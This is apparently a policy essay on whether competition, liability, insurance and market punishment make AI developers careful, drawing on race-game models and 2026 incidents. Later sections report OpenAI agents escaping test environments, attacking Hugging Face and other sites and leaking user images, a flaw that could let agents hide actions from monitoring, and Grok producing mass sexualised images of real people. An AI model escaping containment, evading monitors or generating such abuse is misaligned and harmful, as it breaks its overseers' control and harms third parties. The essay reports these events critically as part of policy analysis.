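| 1.2 (12% a year) | 0.400 | 0.313 | 0.370 | 0.322 |

When the risk of disaster is 3% a year, both companies race. A disaster is then more likely than not within 24 years, but the extra growth is worth more to the companies than the profits they expect to lose. They have no reason to want an agreement to slow down, which would benefit only the people outside the companies who would bear the rest of the damage.

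At 9%, both companies would rather pace, since 0.40 is well above 0.34. But a leader that slows down takes a risk. If its rival also slows down, the leader gets 0.370, which is better than racing. If the rival keeps racing, the leader gets 0.340, slightly less than if it had raced all along. Two companies with the same fears can therefore end up safe or in a race to disaster, depending on whether they trust each other.

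At 12%, racing together is worth only 0.31. A leader now gains by slowing down even if its rival never does, because two years without the danger are worth more than the lost lead. The self-interest claim assumes this situation.

The example also shows that pacing can fail even when the danger is serious. At a hazard of 9%, a leader more than about three years ahead would rather keep racing than wait for its rival to catch up. Two tied companies would also do better to race if they would have to pause for more than about 15 months before safety caught up. Models that are already too capable stay dangerous during a pause, so the companies would give up growth without removing the risk straight away. A slowdown is therefore easiest to start before capabilities get far ahead of safety.

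The cutoffs also rise with the profits from progress. If progress were five times as valuable (α of 100% a year and β of 50%), the cutoffs would be 25% and 50% a year. Few people in the industry describe a danger anywhere near that large. The model assumes that growth continues forever, which no company could manage at that rate, but during a boom only a very strong fear of ruin would outweigh the rewards of racing.

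Faster safety work has the opposite effect. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the original example, the cutoffs fall to 2% and 4%. A hazard of 3%, which previously guaranteed a race, is now high enough to sustain pacing. Companies are more willing to stay safe when they have to give up less growth to do so, so funding safety research can make them more cautious as well as better protected.

### Impatience and secrecy

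In this model, impatience makes a company more reckless only if the danger grows as capabilities pull further ahead of safety. When the hazard is constant, the company weighs the same growth against the same risk at every date, so its discount rate does not affect the cutoffs.

A rising hazard is more realistic than a constant one, and it makes impatience matter a lot. Most of the danger comes late in the race, and an impatient company gives little weight to profits that far off. Suppose the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the safe level, and a company that discounts future profits at 30% a year fears it as much as a constant hazard of 9%. For a company that discounts at 60%, the same rising hazard is equivalent to a constant 5.3%, which is barely enough to sustain pacing. At 90%, it is equivalent to 3.7%, and pacing collapses.

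Secrecy is a more practical problem, because AI companies use models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between when a company develops a capability and when it deploys it. Until deployment, the capability earns no profit, creates no risk and is invisible to the rival. A company that has promised to pace its development can therefore race in secret for the length of the lag. Once the rival finds out, it may start racing too, but the cheater already has a permanent lead.

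Pacing can survive a longer lag when the danger is greater. In the example with a constant hazard, the longest lag it can survive is about six years at a hazard of 9% a year but less than 11 months at 6%. If all the rates were five times as fast, the limit at 6% would fall to about two months. Below the lower cutoff, pacing is impossible however short the lag, and above the upper cutoff it is possible with any lag. But when there is a lag, it also remains possible at every hazard level that both companies race, because neither of two tied companies can reduce the danger alone.

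*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on LessWrong, argues that the AI race, often called a prisoner's dilemma, is one only when the probability of doom is low. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. When the probability of doom is higher, the race becomes a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does.

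Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that secrecy matters as well as the level of danger. At a hazard of 9%, a company that could race forever against a pacing rival without being caught would get a payoff of 0.417, compared with 0.40 from pacing, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival would soon notice and respond, the company does better by pacing too, and the game becomes a stag hunt.

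Companies could therefore gain from letting outsiders see their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators such as METR, similar to the outside assessors that Amodei has offered to admit to Anthropic. Amodei's offer fits this reasoning, since a company that wants its rivals to slow down benefits from being able to prove that it has slowed down itself. Lawfare quotes Anthropic's condition for a meaningful pause, that each lab must verify that "the others have actually stopped". It adds that such an agreement might violate antitrust law before the companies got to the problem of checking it.

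But better monitoring does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* assumes that stopping is permanent and that the danger disappears once both companies stop. If they learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, they may both race until disaster strikes. Faster news removes that outcome, but each company is also tempted to stop only after seeing proof that the other has.

The outcome also depends on how likely each company thinks it is that its rival will never stop. In the version of the *Racing to Ruin* model that adds this doubt, companies with little trust in each other always race to disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop immediately or race forever. Somewhat faster detection can then rule out an immediate stop, because each company loses less by waiting for the other to stop first, but very fast detection makes an immediate stop possible again.

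### How many rivals, and how much winning is worth

Earlier work treated the race as a single decision. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that each choose a safety level between zero and one. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster.

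In the model, the value of winning depends on a team's enmity toward its rivals. A team with zero enmity does not mind if another team builds a successful AI, while a team with an enmity of one considers that as bad as a disaster. Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and that capability matters about as much as skimping on safety. At an enmity of one, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. At an enmity of one half, two teams take full precautions and the risk disappears, but with five teams the chance is still 60%.

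Armstrong and colleagues also find that information usually makes the race more dangerous. If the two hostile teams learn their own capabilities before choosing how careful to be, the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks. This need not contradict the case for embedded evaluators, which depends on a different kind of knowledge. Teams in Armstrong's model learn their own strength and then choose once, whereas a company in Fudenberg and Koh's model sees whether its rival is keeping a bargain and can respond. An evaluator could confirm that a company is staying within an agreed limit without publishing how close the race is.

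*Information Hazards in AI Races* gives examples of both effects from other models. A company that overestimates its rival may spend too much on capability, while a company that learns it is far behind may give up, which lowers the risk.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety, and being first is very valuable. If the same total resources are split among more companies, the industry spends more on speed and less on safety, and the chance that AGI ends in disaster rises.

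Above a certain number of competitors, companies keep racing even though each expects to lose from achieving AGI. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly argues that in a winner-takes-all race, the shared catastrophe cancels out when each side compares going ahead with waiting, so fear of losing dominates.

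Fear of ruin restrains a company only if its own caution makes ruin less likely, which is a serious problem for the claim that self-interest makes companies careful. A leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model can reduce the danger for a while by slowing down, but a company cannot do so if it expects several rivals to build the same AI system anyway.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a single company can help by credibly committing to a slower and safer approach. Its competitors should then slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. Shared rules can have the same effect, so a company may ask for regulation to relieve competitive pressure rather than to protect the public.

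It is less clear whether more competitors make the race worse. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion from the later paper that Polborn co-wrote. In its model, each company decides how tightly to restrict its technology, and looser restrictions make the technology both stronger and more dangerous. Two rivals are the worst case, at least when the gain from winning is small compared with the loss from a catastrophe. With more rivals, a small increase in strength is less likely to change who wins, so companies have less to gain from taking a risk. If the gain from winning is a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, the incentive to loosen restrictions falls by about a third as the number of companies rises from two to five.

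The difference comes mostly from what the models assume about the prize. In Polborn's model, the companies all have a product and could be sharing a market, while in the AGI race model they aim to get there first, and extra companies divide up a fixed pool of resources. The AI market currently looks more like a shared one, with several companies selling similar AI models. *Who'll win AI race?* (Sweet, 2026) reports that the economist Jason Furman expects being first to matter only in some areas. If the companies agreed with him, they would have much less reason to race.

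Even when companies share a market, their relative position can affect when they stop developing. In one example in *Racing to Ruin*, two companies that always split the market evenly stop when the hazard reaches 0.3. If a more capable model wins a moderately larger share, they may continue until the hazard reaches 0.8.

Many of the leaders also think a great deal depends on who wins. In *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, Cowen (2026) draws on a forthcoming book by the journalist Kevin Roose to argue that Amodei, Altman and Musk each believe the others cannot be trusted with extremely powerful AI. Armstrong and colleagues call this enmity, and in their model it always makes the race more dangerous. A leader's sincere fear of what a rival would do with powerful AI can therefore speed up the race. Cowen would prefer all the leading companies to finish roughly level.

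Company leaders may also have personal stakes. A reader commenting on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* suggested that someone who expects advanced AI to cure ageing might see fast development as a chance to avoid dying. Such a person could accept a risk that would make no sense for the company's shareholders, let alone the public.

Competition can also slow companies down. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a company may delay a product to learn from a rival's experience with a risky one. A first-mover advantage encourages companies to release too early instead, and early release is more likely when they use similar technology. Frontier labs build broadly similar models, so premature release seems the bigger worry.

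*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had participants choose between safe and unsafe development while competing with an opponent. Participants responded to what the opponent had just done, and were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind. This matches the follower in Fudenberg and Koh's model, who always races to catch up. People playing a simplified game may behave differently from executives with billions of dollars at stake, but the result suggests that a company's caution could disappear once it loses its lead.

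### When the developer survives the disaster

In all of these models, a disaster ruins the companies as well as everyone else. That assumption makes sense for human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI, but it is much less plausible for misuse. A terrorist could use an AI model to make a pathogen that kills a million people, and the developer might still have customers, staff and computers the next day.

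Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish recoverable catastrophes from unrecoverable ones and note that people can cause severe harm by misusing systems with little autonomy. A misuse disaster could therefore happen with a weaker model than an AI takeover would require, and the industry would be more likely to survive it.

Suppose that, in the worked example, disasters happen at a rate of 12% a year while the companies race, but only one in four puts the companies out of business. The companies' own risk is then 3% a year, though the danger to everyone else is still 12%. A leader whose own risk was 12% would slow down even without its rival's cooperation. At 3%, both companies race, and racing is worth 0.43 to them, compared with 0.40 for pacing.

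Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that the companies they model care only about lost profits, and say that restraint would be easier to sustain if companies also counted harm to society. Courts could make companies pay for part of that harm, but only up to a limit, and the amount would depend on damages and insurance. A company that survives a misuse disaster could also lose customers or face new regulation, so it still has some reason to fear one, though less than the models suppose.

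The papers' models also assume that the danger depends on the most capable AI system, but a slowdown by Anthropic and OpenAI would not stop attackers who already get what they need from an open-weight system. Nobody can recall released weights, so *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* describes them reasonably well when it assumes that capabilities above the safe level remain dangerous during a pause. *Racing to Ruin* describes them poorly because it assumes that the danger ends as soon as development stops.

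Fear of disaster hardly applies to misuse by governments or by a company's own leaders, which may even benefit the company. If the hazard to the company itself is close to zero, two profit-seeking companies will always race, however much harm the misuse does to others.

### When companies disagree about the danger

The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model know the hazard and agree about it, while real companies have to guess. According to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of disaster from AI at 10% or more. Altman has said only that it is "not zero", and Hassabis that it is probably not negligible.

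These are estimates of the chance that AI will ever cause a disaster, so they cannot be compared directly with a yearly hazard. They also mostly concern AI takeover, so they are weak evidence of how likely the leaders think a catastrophic misuse is. Even if the leaders agreed about the odds, they could disagree about what to do. The LessWrong post calculates that if doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, holding back together becomes stable once the probability of doom is above 10%. If doom is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%.

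When companies disagree about the hazard, the less worried one determines whether they race. Suppose one company in the worked example thinks the hazard is 9% and its rival thinks it is 3%. The rival will race whatever the first company does. The first company would have preferred to pace together, but it now does better to race as well, so both race despite its greater concern.

Polborn finds something similar when companies agree about the danger but value winning differently. They all end up with equally loose restrictions, and the level of restriction they can sustain depends only on the company that most wants to win. This is a problem for the claim that companies share a priority on misuse, because it is not enough for most of them to be careful.

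The same thing happens when the companies make honest mistakes. If five companies each estimate the danger and their estimates are right on average, the company with the lowest estimate will still tend to be too optimistic, and the others may have to keep up with it. A company also has a financial reason to believe a low estimate, since a high one would mean giving up growth.

Companies can learn only slowly from experience how likely a disaster is. If the hazard is 3% a year, the chance of a year without a disaster is about 97%, and if it is 9%, the chance is still about 91%. A year without a disaster is therefore almost as likely under the higher estimate as under the lower one, so a company that treats it as proof that racing is safe is relying on very weak evidence.

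## How much of a catastrophe's cost a company would pay

When a developer can survive a disaster that a criminal causes with its model, its incentive to prevent such a disaster depends largely on how much of the damage a court would make it pay for. Zuckerberg gives liability as a main reason to trust the labs, which is reasonable for harms of ordinary size.

### What a company saves by being careful

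Liability is meant to make a company bear the losses it causes other people. A company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes will take any precaution that costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. These are the same precautions society would want it to take, and no regulator has to work out what they are.

A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay the full damages a court could award. The damages beyond its means don't deter it, because its shareholders can lose their whole investment but don't owe victims the rest.

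Suppose a precaution costs c and lowers the probability of a disaster by Δp. If the disaster would do harm H, society gains from the precaution when c is less than Δp × H. If a company is worth V and cares only about profit, it gains when c is less than Δp times the smaller of H and V.

Baker's example of a $5 trillion harm comes from the policy writer Dean Ball, who imagined a cyberattack with an Anthropic model while Anthropic was worth $800 billion. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of such an attack is 1% a year and that a safety measure would cut it to 0.5%. Society saves 0.5% of $5 trillion, or $25 billion a year on average. The company saves 0.5% of its $800 billion value, or $4 billion. If the measure costs $10 billion a year, it is well worth it for society, but the company rejects it because it would lose $6 billion a year.

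The table shows how much the same measure would save companies of different sizes. The last column is for harms that victims often can't prove in court, which are common in cases of misuse.

| Company's value | Yearly saving if it always has to pay | Yearly saving if it has to pay one time in four |
|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | $300 million | $75 million |
| $800 billion | $4 billion | $1 billion |
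| $3 trillion | $15 billion | $3.75 billion |

Only the $3 trillion company would pay $10 billion for the measure, and only if it were sure a court would hold it responsible. Liability therefore works better on a large company like Google or Microsoft than on a startup, unless the large company can confine its liability to a subsidiary. It works worst on a small developer whose model is nearly as dangerous as the leaders'.

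A judgment-proof company still has a reason to prevent disaster. Baker assumes that the $5 trillion attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening and that each extra dollar spent on safety achieves less than the one before. The company's stake here is only 8% of society's, but it would still spend $13.3 million on safety, compared with the $35.2 million that would be best for society. It would spend more than a third of the best amount because the cheapest and most effective measures come first.

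Baker caps the company's loss at $400 billion, reasoning that paying out half its value would bankrupt it. Victims may not be able to collect more than that, but the owners would lose the company's full $800 billion value, so their incentive to be careful is probably somewhat stronger than Baker calculates.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) gave a less pessimistic assessment of whether AI companies could pay damages of $20 billion. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could do so easily. Many of the startups probably could not, though OpenAI and Anthropic might have been able to raise the money from investors. Trout concluded that other problems, including the race for market share and overconfident founders, distort the industry's incentives more than inability to pay does. The leading startups have grown a great deal since then. Trout put Anthropic's value at about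 $60 billion, less than a tenth of the figure Ball gave in May 2026.

The two assessments are compatible because they concern disasters of very different sizes. A harm of $20 billion is 0.4% of the harm in Ball's example. Liability can be a serious deterrent against the smaller disaster and a weak one against the larger one. People who disagree about whether liability works often have different disasters in mind.

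There is evidence that companies respond to this limit. Trout cites studies of environmental damage, including one on oil and gas drilling, that found strong signs that companies take less care when bankruptcy protects them. A company may also expect the government to rescue it. If officials consider a lab vital to national security, they might use loans or contracts to keep it in business after a disaster, and its owners would lose less than the lab's full value.

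### When a criminal does the damage

In a misuse case, victims may get nothing even from a company that can afford to pay. They usually have to show that the harm would not have happened, or would have been smaller, without the company's carelessness. The company can argue that the criminal would have used another model. This defence gets stronger as open-weight models improve.

The company can also point out that someone else chose to commit the crime. Courts often don't hold a careless party liable for harm caused by another person's deliberate crime, unless it should have foreseen that crime. AI companies would struggle to argue that they couldn't have foreseen it, since their safety frameworks list bioterrorism and cyberattacks, and their threat reports describe actual cases. A company that investigates misuse and publishes its findings may therefore be easier to sue than one that doesn't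 investigate.

Many harms are also impossible to trace, especially when attackers use downloaded models or split their work between accounts. The records that help a company catch criminals could also help victims prove their case, so liability gives the company some reason to keep fewer records. Trout adds that developers are unlikely to be liable for many harms that arise when large numbers of AI agents interact, because it would be hard to establish which agent caused them.

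These gaps weaken the incentive to prevent small crimes as well as catastrophes. If a fraud costs its victims $10 million and they have a 1% chance of recovering that money from the developer, the developer expects to pay $100,000. It could afford the full $10 million, but it has little reason to spend more than $100,000 on preventing the fraud.

Liability is weaker still against misuse by governments and company leaders. People under lawful surveillance usually have no claim against the company that supplied the software, and a leader who used AI to take over a country would have little to fear from its courts.

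Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in June 2026, may show how judges deal with a criminal's use of a chatbot. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that the claims include negligence, strict liability (responsibility for harm without proof of carelessness) and public nuisance. The suit cites the alleged use of ChatGPT by a man accused of a mass shooting at Florida State University, but much of it concerns harm to ChatGPT's own users.

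The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) also names Altman as a defendant. Personal liability could not cover the cost of a large disaster, but it would fall on the person who makes the decisions and would still apply if the company went bankrupt. The state wants damages and civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Such penalties are trivial for OpenAI unless the court finds very many violations.

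### California, the FTC and Congress

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July break-in at Hugging Face. It accuses the company of creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community at large, and of breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

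The complaint argues, in part, that people and organisations who rely on the internet should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. It also points out that OpenAI itself has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

California is asking a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Such an order avoids the judgment-proof problem because it makes the company take precautions now, however much it could pay after a disaster. But the court then has to decide which precautions are necessary, a difficult job that liability was supposed to leave to the company.

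OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards that followed the incident. The comparison with other labs would help OpenAI more in a negligence case, where courts often judge a company against its industry's normal practice. That standard can be very low if every lab is careless in the same way.

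This suit shows that states are willing to act before a catastrophe, though it will not settle much about misuse, since OpenAI's models acted without a criminal's instructions. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) notes that California had been investigating for two months. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over its chatbot's effects on users. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports that a coalition of 15 states has separately demanded answers about the break-in.

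The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, is also investigating. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

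The FTC is relying on its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, and California similarly accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards. Laws against deception are good at making companies keep their promises, but have less force against a company that promises very little. They could therefore discourage companies from making the detailed public commitments that let outsiders compare labs.

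In Congress, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that the draft has one Republican backer and that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The liability rule clearly covers a model that breaks into another company on its own. It is less clear whether it covers a model that does what a criminal asks, because the criminal intended the result even though the developer did not. Whatever the final wording, a new right to sue would not increase the amount a bankrupt company can pay.

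### Could the courts close the gap?

People who trust existing tort law, the law on compensation for harm, have a good reply to the judgment-proof argument. Most disasters are much smaller than $5 trillion, and the same precautions often work against large and small ones. A filter that stops a criminal from crippling one hospital may also stop an attack on every hospital in the country. A company that fears ordinary lawsuits would then also protect the public from catastrophes.

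This reply is more convincing for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. Small cyberattacks are frequent, so a company can expect regular claims, at least if victims can trace the attacks. Small bioweapon attacks are too rare to produce regular lawsuits, so a company could neglect that danger for years without paying anything.

Trout raises a different objection, that the judgment-proof model assumes a company cares only about its current assets. Its leaders may also care about future profits, their reputations or their place in history. Trout doubts that Altman or Musk would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. This is only an intuition, but if having more money at stake would hardly change what they do, the threat of a lawsuit won't make them much more careful either.

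Punitive damages, which a court adds to ordinary compensation, could correct some of the shortfall. If victims prove only one case in four, making the company pay four times the harm in each proven case restores its full incentive to be careful. This works as long as the company can afford the larger payment.

A company would have to pay in advance for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), proposed adding punitive damages to smaller cases in which a company risked something much worse. Suppose that for every $5 trillion catastrophe there are 1,000 incidents with the same underlying cause, each doing $10 million of damage. A company worth $800 billion could not pay the other $4.2 trillion of the catastrophe's cost, so courts could add $4.2 billion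 to the damages in each of the smaller cases.

The idea makes economic sense, but $4.2 billion is 420 times the actual damage in each case. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely exceed a single-digit multiple of compensation. A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and the companies disagree about that chance. Smaller punitive awards would still help, but they would provide only a fraction of the missing incentive.

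### What insurers cover

Insurance is another way to make a company pay for a disaster before it happens. A company that takes more risk pays a higher premium every year, so it saves money by becoming safer, even if it could never cover the cost of a disaster.

Existing policies probably cover most of the small accidents AI has caused so far, such as invented facts and copyright violations. Some newer products cover AI failures specifically. But Trout reports that insurers are adding more AI exclusions to their general policies, and that these policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. A state-backed attack on a power grid with the help of AI could fall under two of these exclusions. Limits on each claim reduce the cover further. If a policy pays at most $5 million per claim and one data breach leads to 50 lawsuits,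 the insurer pays only $5 million in total.

Even willing insurers could not cover the largest disasters. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of coverage, and that American property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of around $1.1 trillion. That surplus would pay for less than a quarter of a $5 trillion disaster. Anthropic's October prospectus, which Nolan quotes, warned that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might be unable to pay after a catastrophic incident.

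Premiums alone would therefore do little to close the gap in the worked example. A fair price for $20 billion of cover would be $200 million a year at a 1% risk and $100 million at 0.5%. The safety measure would save the company $100 million in premiums on top of the $4 billion it already saves. The company would still refuse to spend $10 billion on the measure.

### When insurance can do a regulator's work

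Insurers can also inspect a company, require particular protections and pay for safety research. Trout thinks they could do the most good this way. But a company insured against a loss has less reason to prevent it, a problem known as moral hazard. Insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect.

According to Trout, that is most likely when the insurer specialises in one industry, covers a few large companies and stands to lose a lot from a single disaster. It also helps if the companies own the insurer, because they have a direct interest in each other's safety. Liability should be clear and strict, because otherwise an insurer can save money by helping its customers avoid blame (for example, by burying damaging information) rather than by making them safer.

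The American nuclear industry comes closest to this. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plant operators set up a body to inspect each other's plants, and the industry's jointly owned insurer now requires membership and uses the inspections when it sets premiums. Trout considers this an unusually successful case of self-regulation. But the operators already had liability insurance from a specialist company at the time of the accident, and it did not prevent it.

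Trout proposes a legal requirement modelled partly on this system. Only the most advanced AI developers would have to buy cover, for at least about $2 billion each, and it could not exclude weapons of mass destruction or attacks on infrastructure. They could not use a subsidiary that insures only its parent, since a company has little reason to be strict with itself. Insurers told Trout that a few of them might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover, for a yearly premium of 6–10% of the limit. The market would probably fail for cover much above $500 million, so the government would have to push the labs to form a joint insurer or force existing insurers to share the risk.

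Trout works for a company that insures AI, which is a reason for some scepticism about a plan for more insurance. But the same paper argues against requiring broad cover for small accidents, even though that requirement would bring more customers to companies like Trout's.

Two other scholars, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, doubt that insurers could tell a safe AI company from a dangerous one, because insurers have often failed to tell which companies had good cybersecurity. Trout answers that insurers could at least charge more to companies that operate on a larger scale and refuse cover to any that lacked basic protections. Insurers have also coped fairly well with large cyberattacks they knew were possible. NotPetya, an attack in 2017, cost them about $3 billion, but claims that year came to only about a third of cyber premiums. Insurers do much worse with dangers they haven't thought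 of, which is a serious weakness when AI changes every few months.

Compulsory insurance would also fail to deter some kinds of misuse. A company can't insure against harm that it does on purpose, so an insurer would have little influence over a leader who misuses the company's own models. The insurer would have no reason to object to a government contract for lawful surveillance, because the contract might never lead to a claim.

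Against misuse by criminals and hostile states, the inspections would probably be more useful than the $2 billion of cover, but only if the labs had to act on what the inspectors found. In the nuclear industry, inspectors rely mostly on peer pressure, but they are backed by a federal regulator that can revoke a plant's licence. No American agency yet licenses frontier AI models.

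## What safety failures have cost the companies responsible

Courts and insurers would make a company pay for only part of a catastrophe, but customers and investors can also punish it by leaving. If enough of them do, the company could collapse without ever losing a lawsuit. No AI company has yet caused a disaster on the scale that people making this argument have in mind. The closest evidence comes from smaller failures at OpenAI, xAI and the chatbot company Character.AI, and from what happened to airlines and chemical companies after their accidents.

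### OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI discovered on 20 July 2026 that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. It soon acknowledged dozens of other incidents, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. Some affected government websites in the US and Australia, and in others agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

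Customers barely seemed to mind the safety failures, as OpenAI's revenue reached a record $10 billion in the July to September quarter. The figures below come from 孙 (2026), *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿*, a Chinese summary of what OpenAI told its investors. The second-quarter revenue is calculated from the loss and the margin.

| | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | About $6.7 billion | $10 billion |
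| Growth on the previous quarter | 17% | Nearly 50% |
| Operating loss | $10.1 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | −150% | −109% |

OpenAI's revenue from business customers doubled in three months, its consumer revenue grew by 20%, and it gained about 22 million paying users. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes the growth to new models, aggressive price cuts and a greater focus on agents.

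OpenAI's revenue might have grown even faster without the break-in. A comparison with Anthropic helps a little, because customers who left OpenAI over safety would probably have gone there. Anthropic's revenue rose by about 47% in the same quarter, to $17 billion, so the two companies grew at almost the same rate. Anthropic's growth had slowed while OpenAI's had recovered, which is the opposite of what we would expect if many customers had switched over safety. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Anthropic's own models had hacked three companies during tests, and many businesses probably have contracts that they could not leave within ten weeks.

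Investors were more cautious than customers. In March they valued OpenAI at $852 billion, including the $122 billion they had just invested. *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion in September and cut it to $1.25 trillion in October after some investors objected to the price. It also lowered its fundraising target from at least $30 billion to at most $20 billion. About $11 billion had arrived by early November. OpenAI extended the round in December, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (Pritchard, 2026).

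Even if the break-in explained the whole price cut, it would have cost OpenAI about 11% of the valuation it wanted and left it worth 47% more than in March. The break-in probably explains much less of the cut. 金融界's *OpenAI完成约110亿美元新一轮融资首轮交割 估值达1.25万亿美元* (2026) attributes the cut to a sell-off in AI shares and worry about the industry's spending on equipment.

OpenAI also put off selling shares to the public. In September, Altman ruled out a 2026 listing, saying it would be an ill-advised moment to go public "given everything happening with safety". Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, notes that a 2027 date for the listing had already surfaced in June, when the explanation was that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, adds that SpaceX's shares had tumbled soon after it went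 public, and that markets had been volatile ever since.

The safety reason for the delay may still be true. By September OpenAI was asking private investors for well over $1 trillion, so its original worry about price may have faded. But OpenAI was already planning the delay before the break-in, so the delay can't count as a cost of the break-in. Altman also presented the delay as an advantage, saying he was happy to do the safety work "as a private company", according to *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026).

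OpenAI's clearest loss was time. Even after the two-week pause that began in late July, some of its largest planned training runs were still on hold on 18 August, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). On 20 September an agent again got out of its test environment and reached a public chatbot. The first fixes had not been enough, so OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models a second time.

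During this pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out, and fixed the previously unknown flaws the agents found. It resumed on 1 October with internet access barred. Three weeks later, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, disclosed that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several more weaknesses. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked this.

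Several weeks of delay hurt a company in a race, but the break-in was only one reason for the delay. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* also attributes the August slowdown to Astra's hacking skills, and OpenAI would have needed tighter security for that model anyway. OpenAI still released Astra in early September and a much cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, on the last day of the second pause, so customers had little reason to notice that anything had stopped.

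OpenAI has so far lost some time and money, and perhaps a little of its valuation, because of the break-in, but these losses have come nowhere near destroying the business. California's lawsuit and the FTC inquiry could still add to them.

### Grok's images of real people

The Grok scandal shows better than the break-in whether companies face consequences for misuse, because users deliberately asked for the harmful material. In late December 2025, people on the social network X began telling Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women in photographs, and it posted the results publicly.

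The New York Times counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days, of which about 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including around 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI had some warning, since users had found in May 2025 that they could use Grok to remove women's clothing in images.

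xAI at first answered press questions with an automatic message, "Legacy Media Lies". Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations. In mid-January, after California's attorney general also opened one, X announced technical measures to stop Grok from putting real people into revealing clothing. It also limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. Critics said X was charging for abuse, although payment records make abusers easier to identify.

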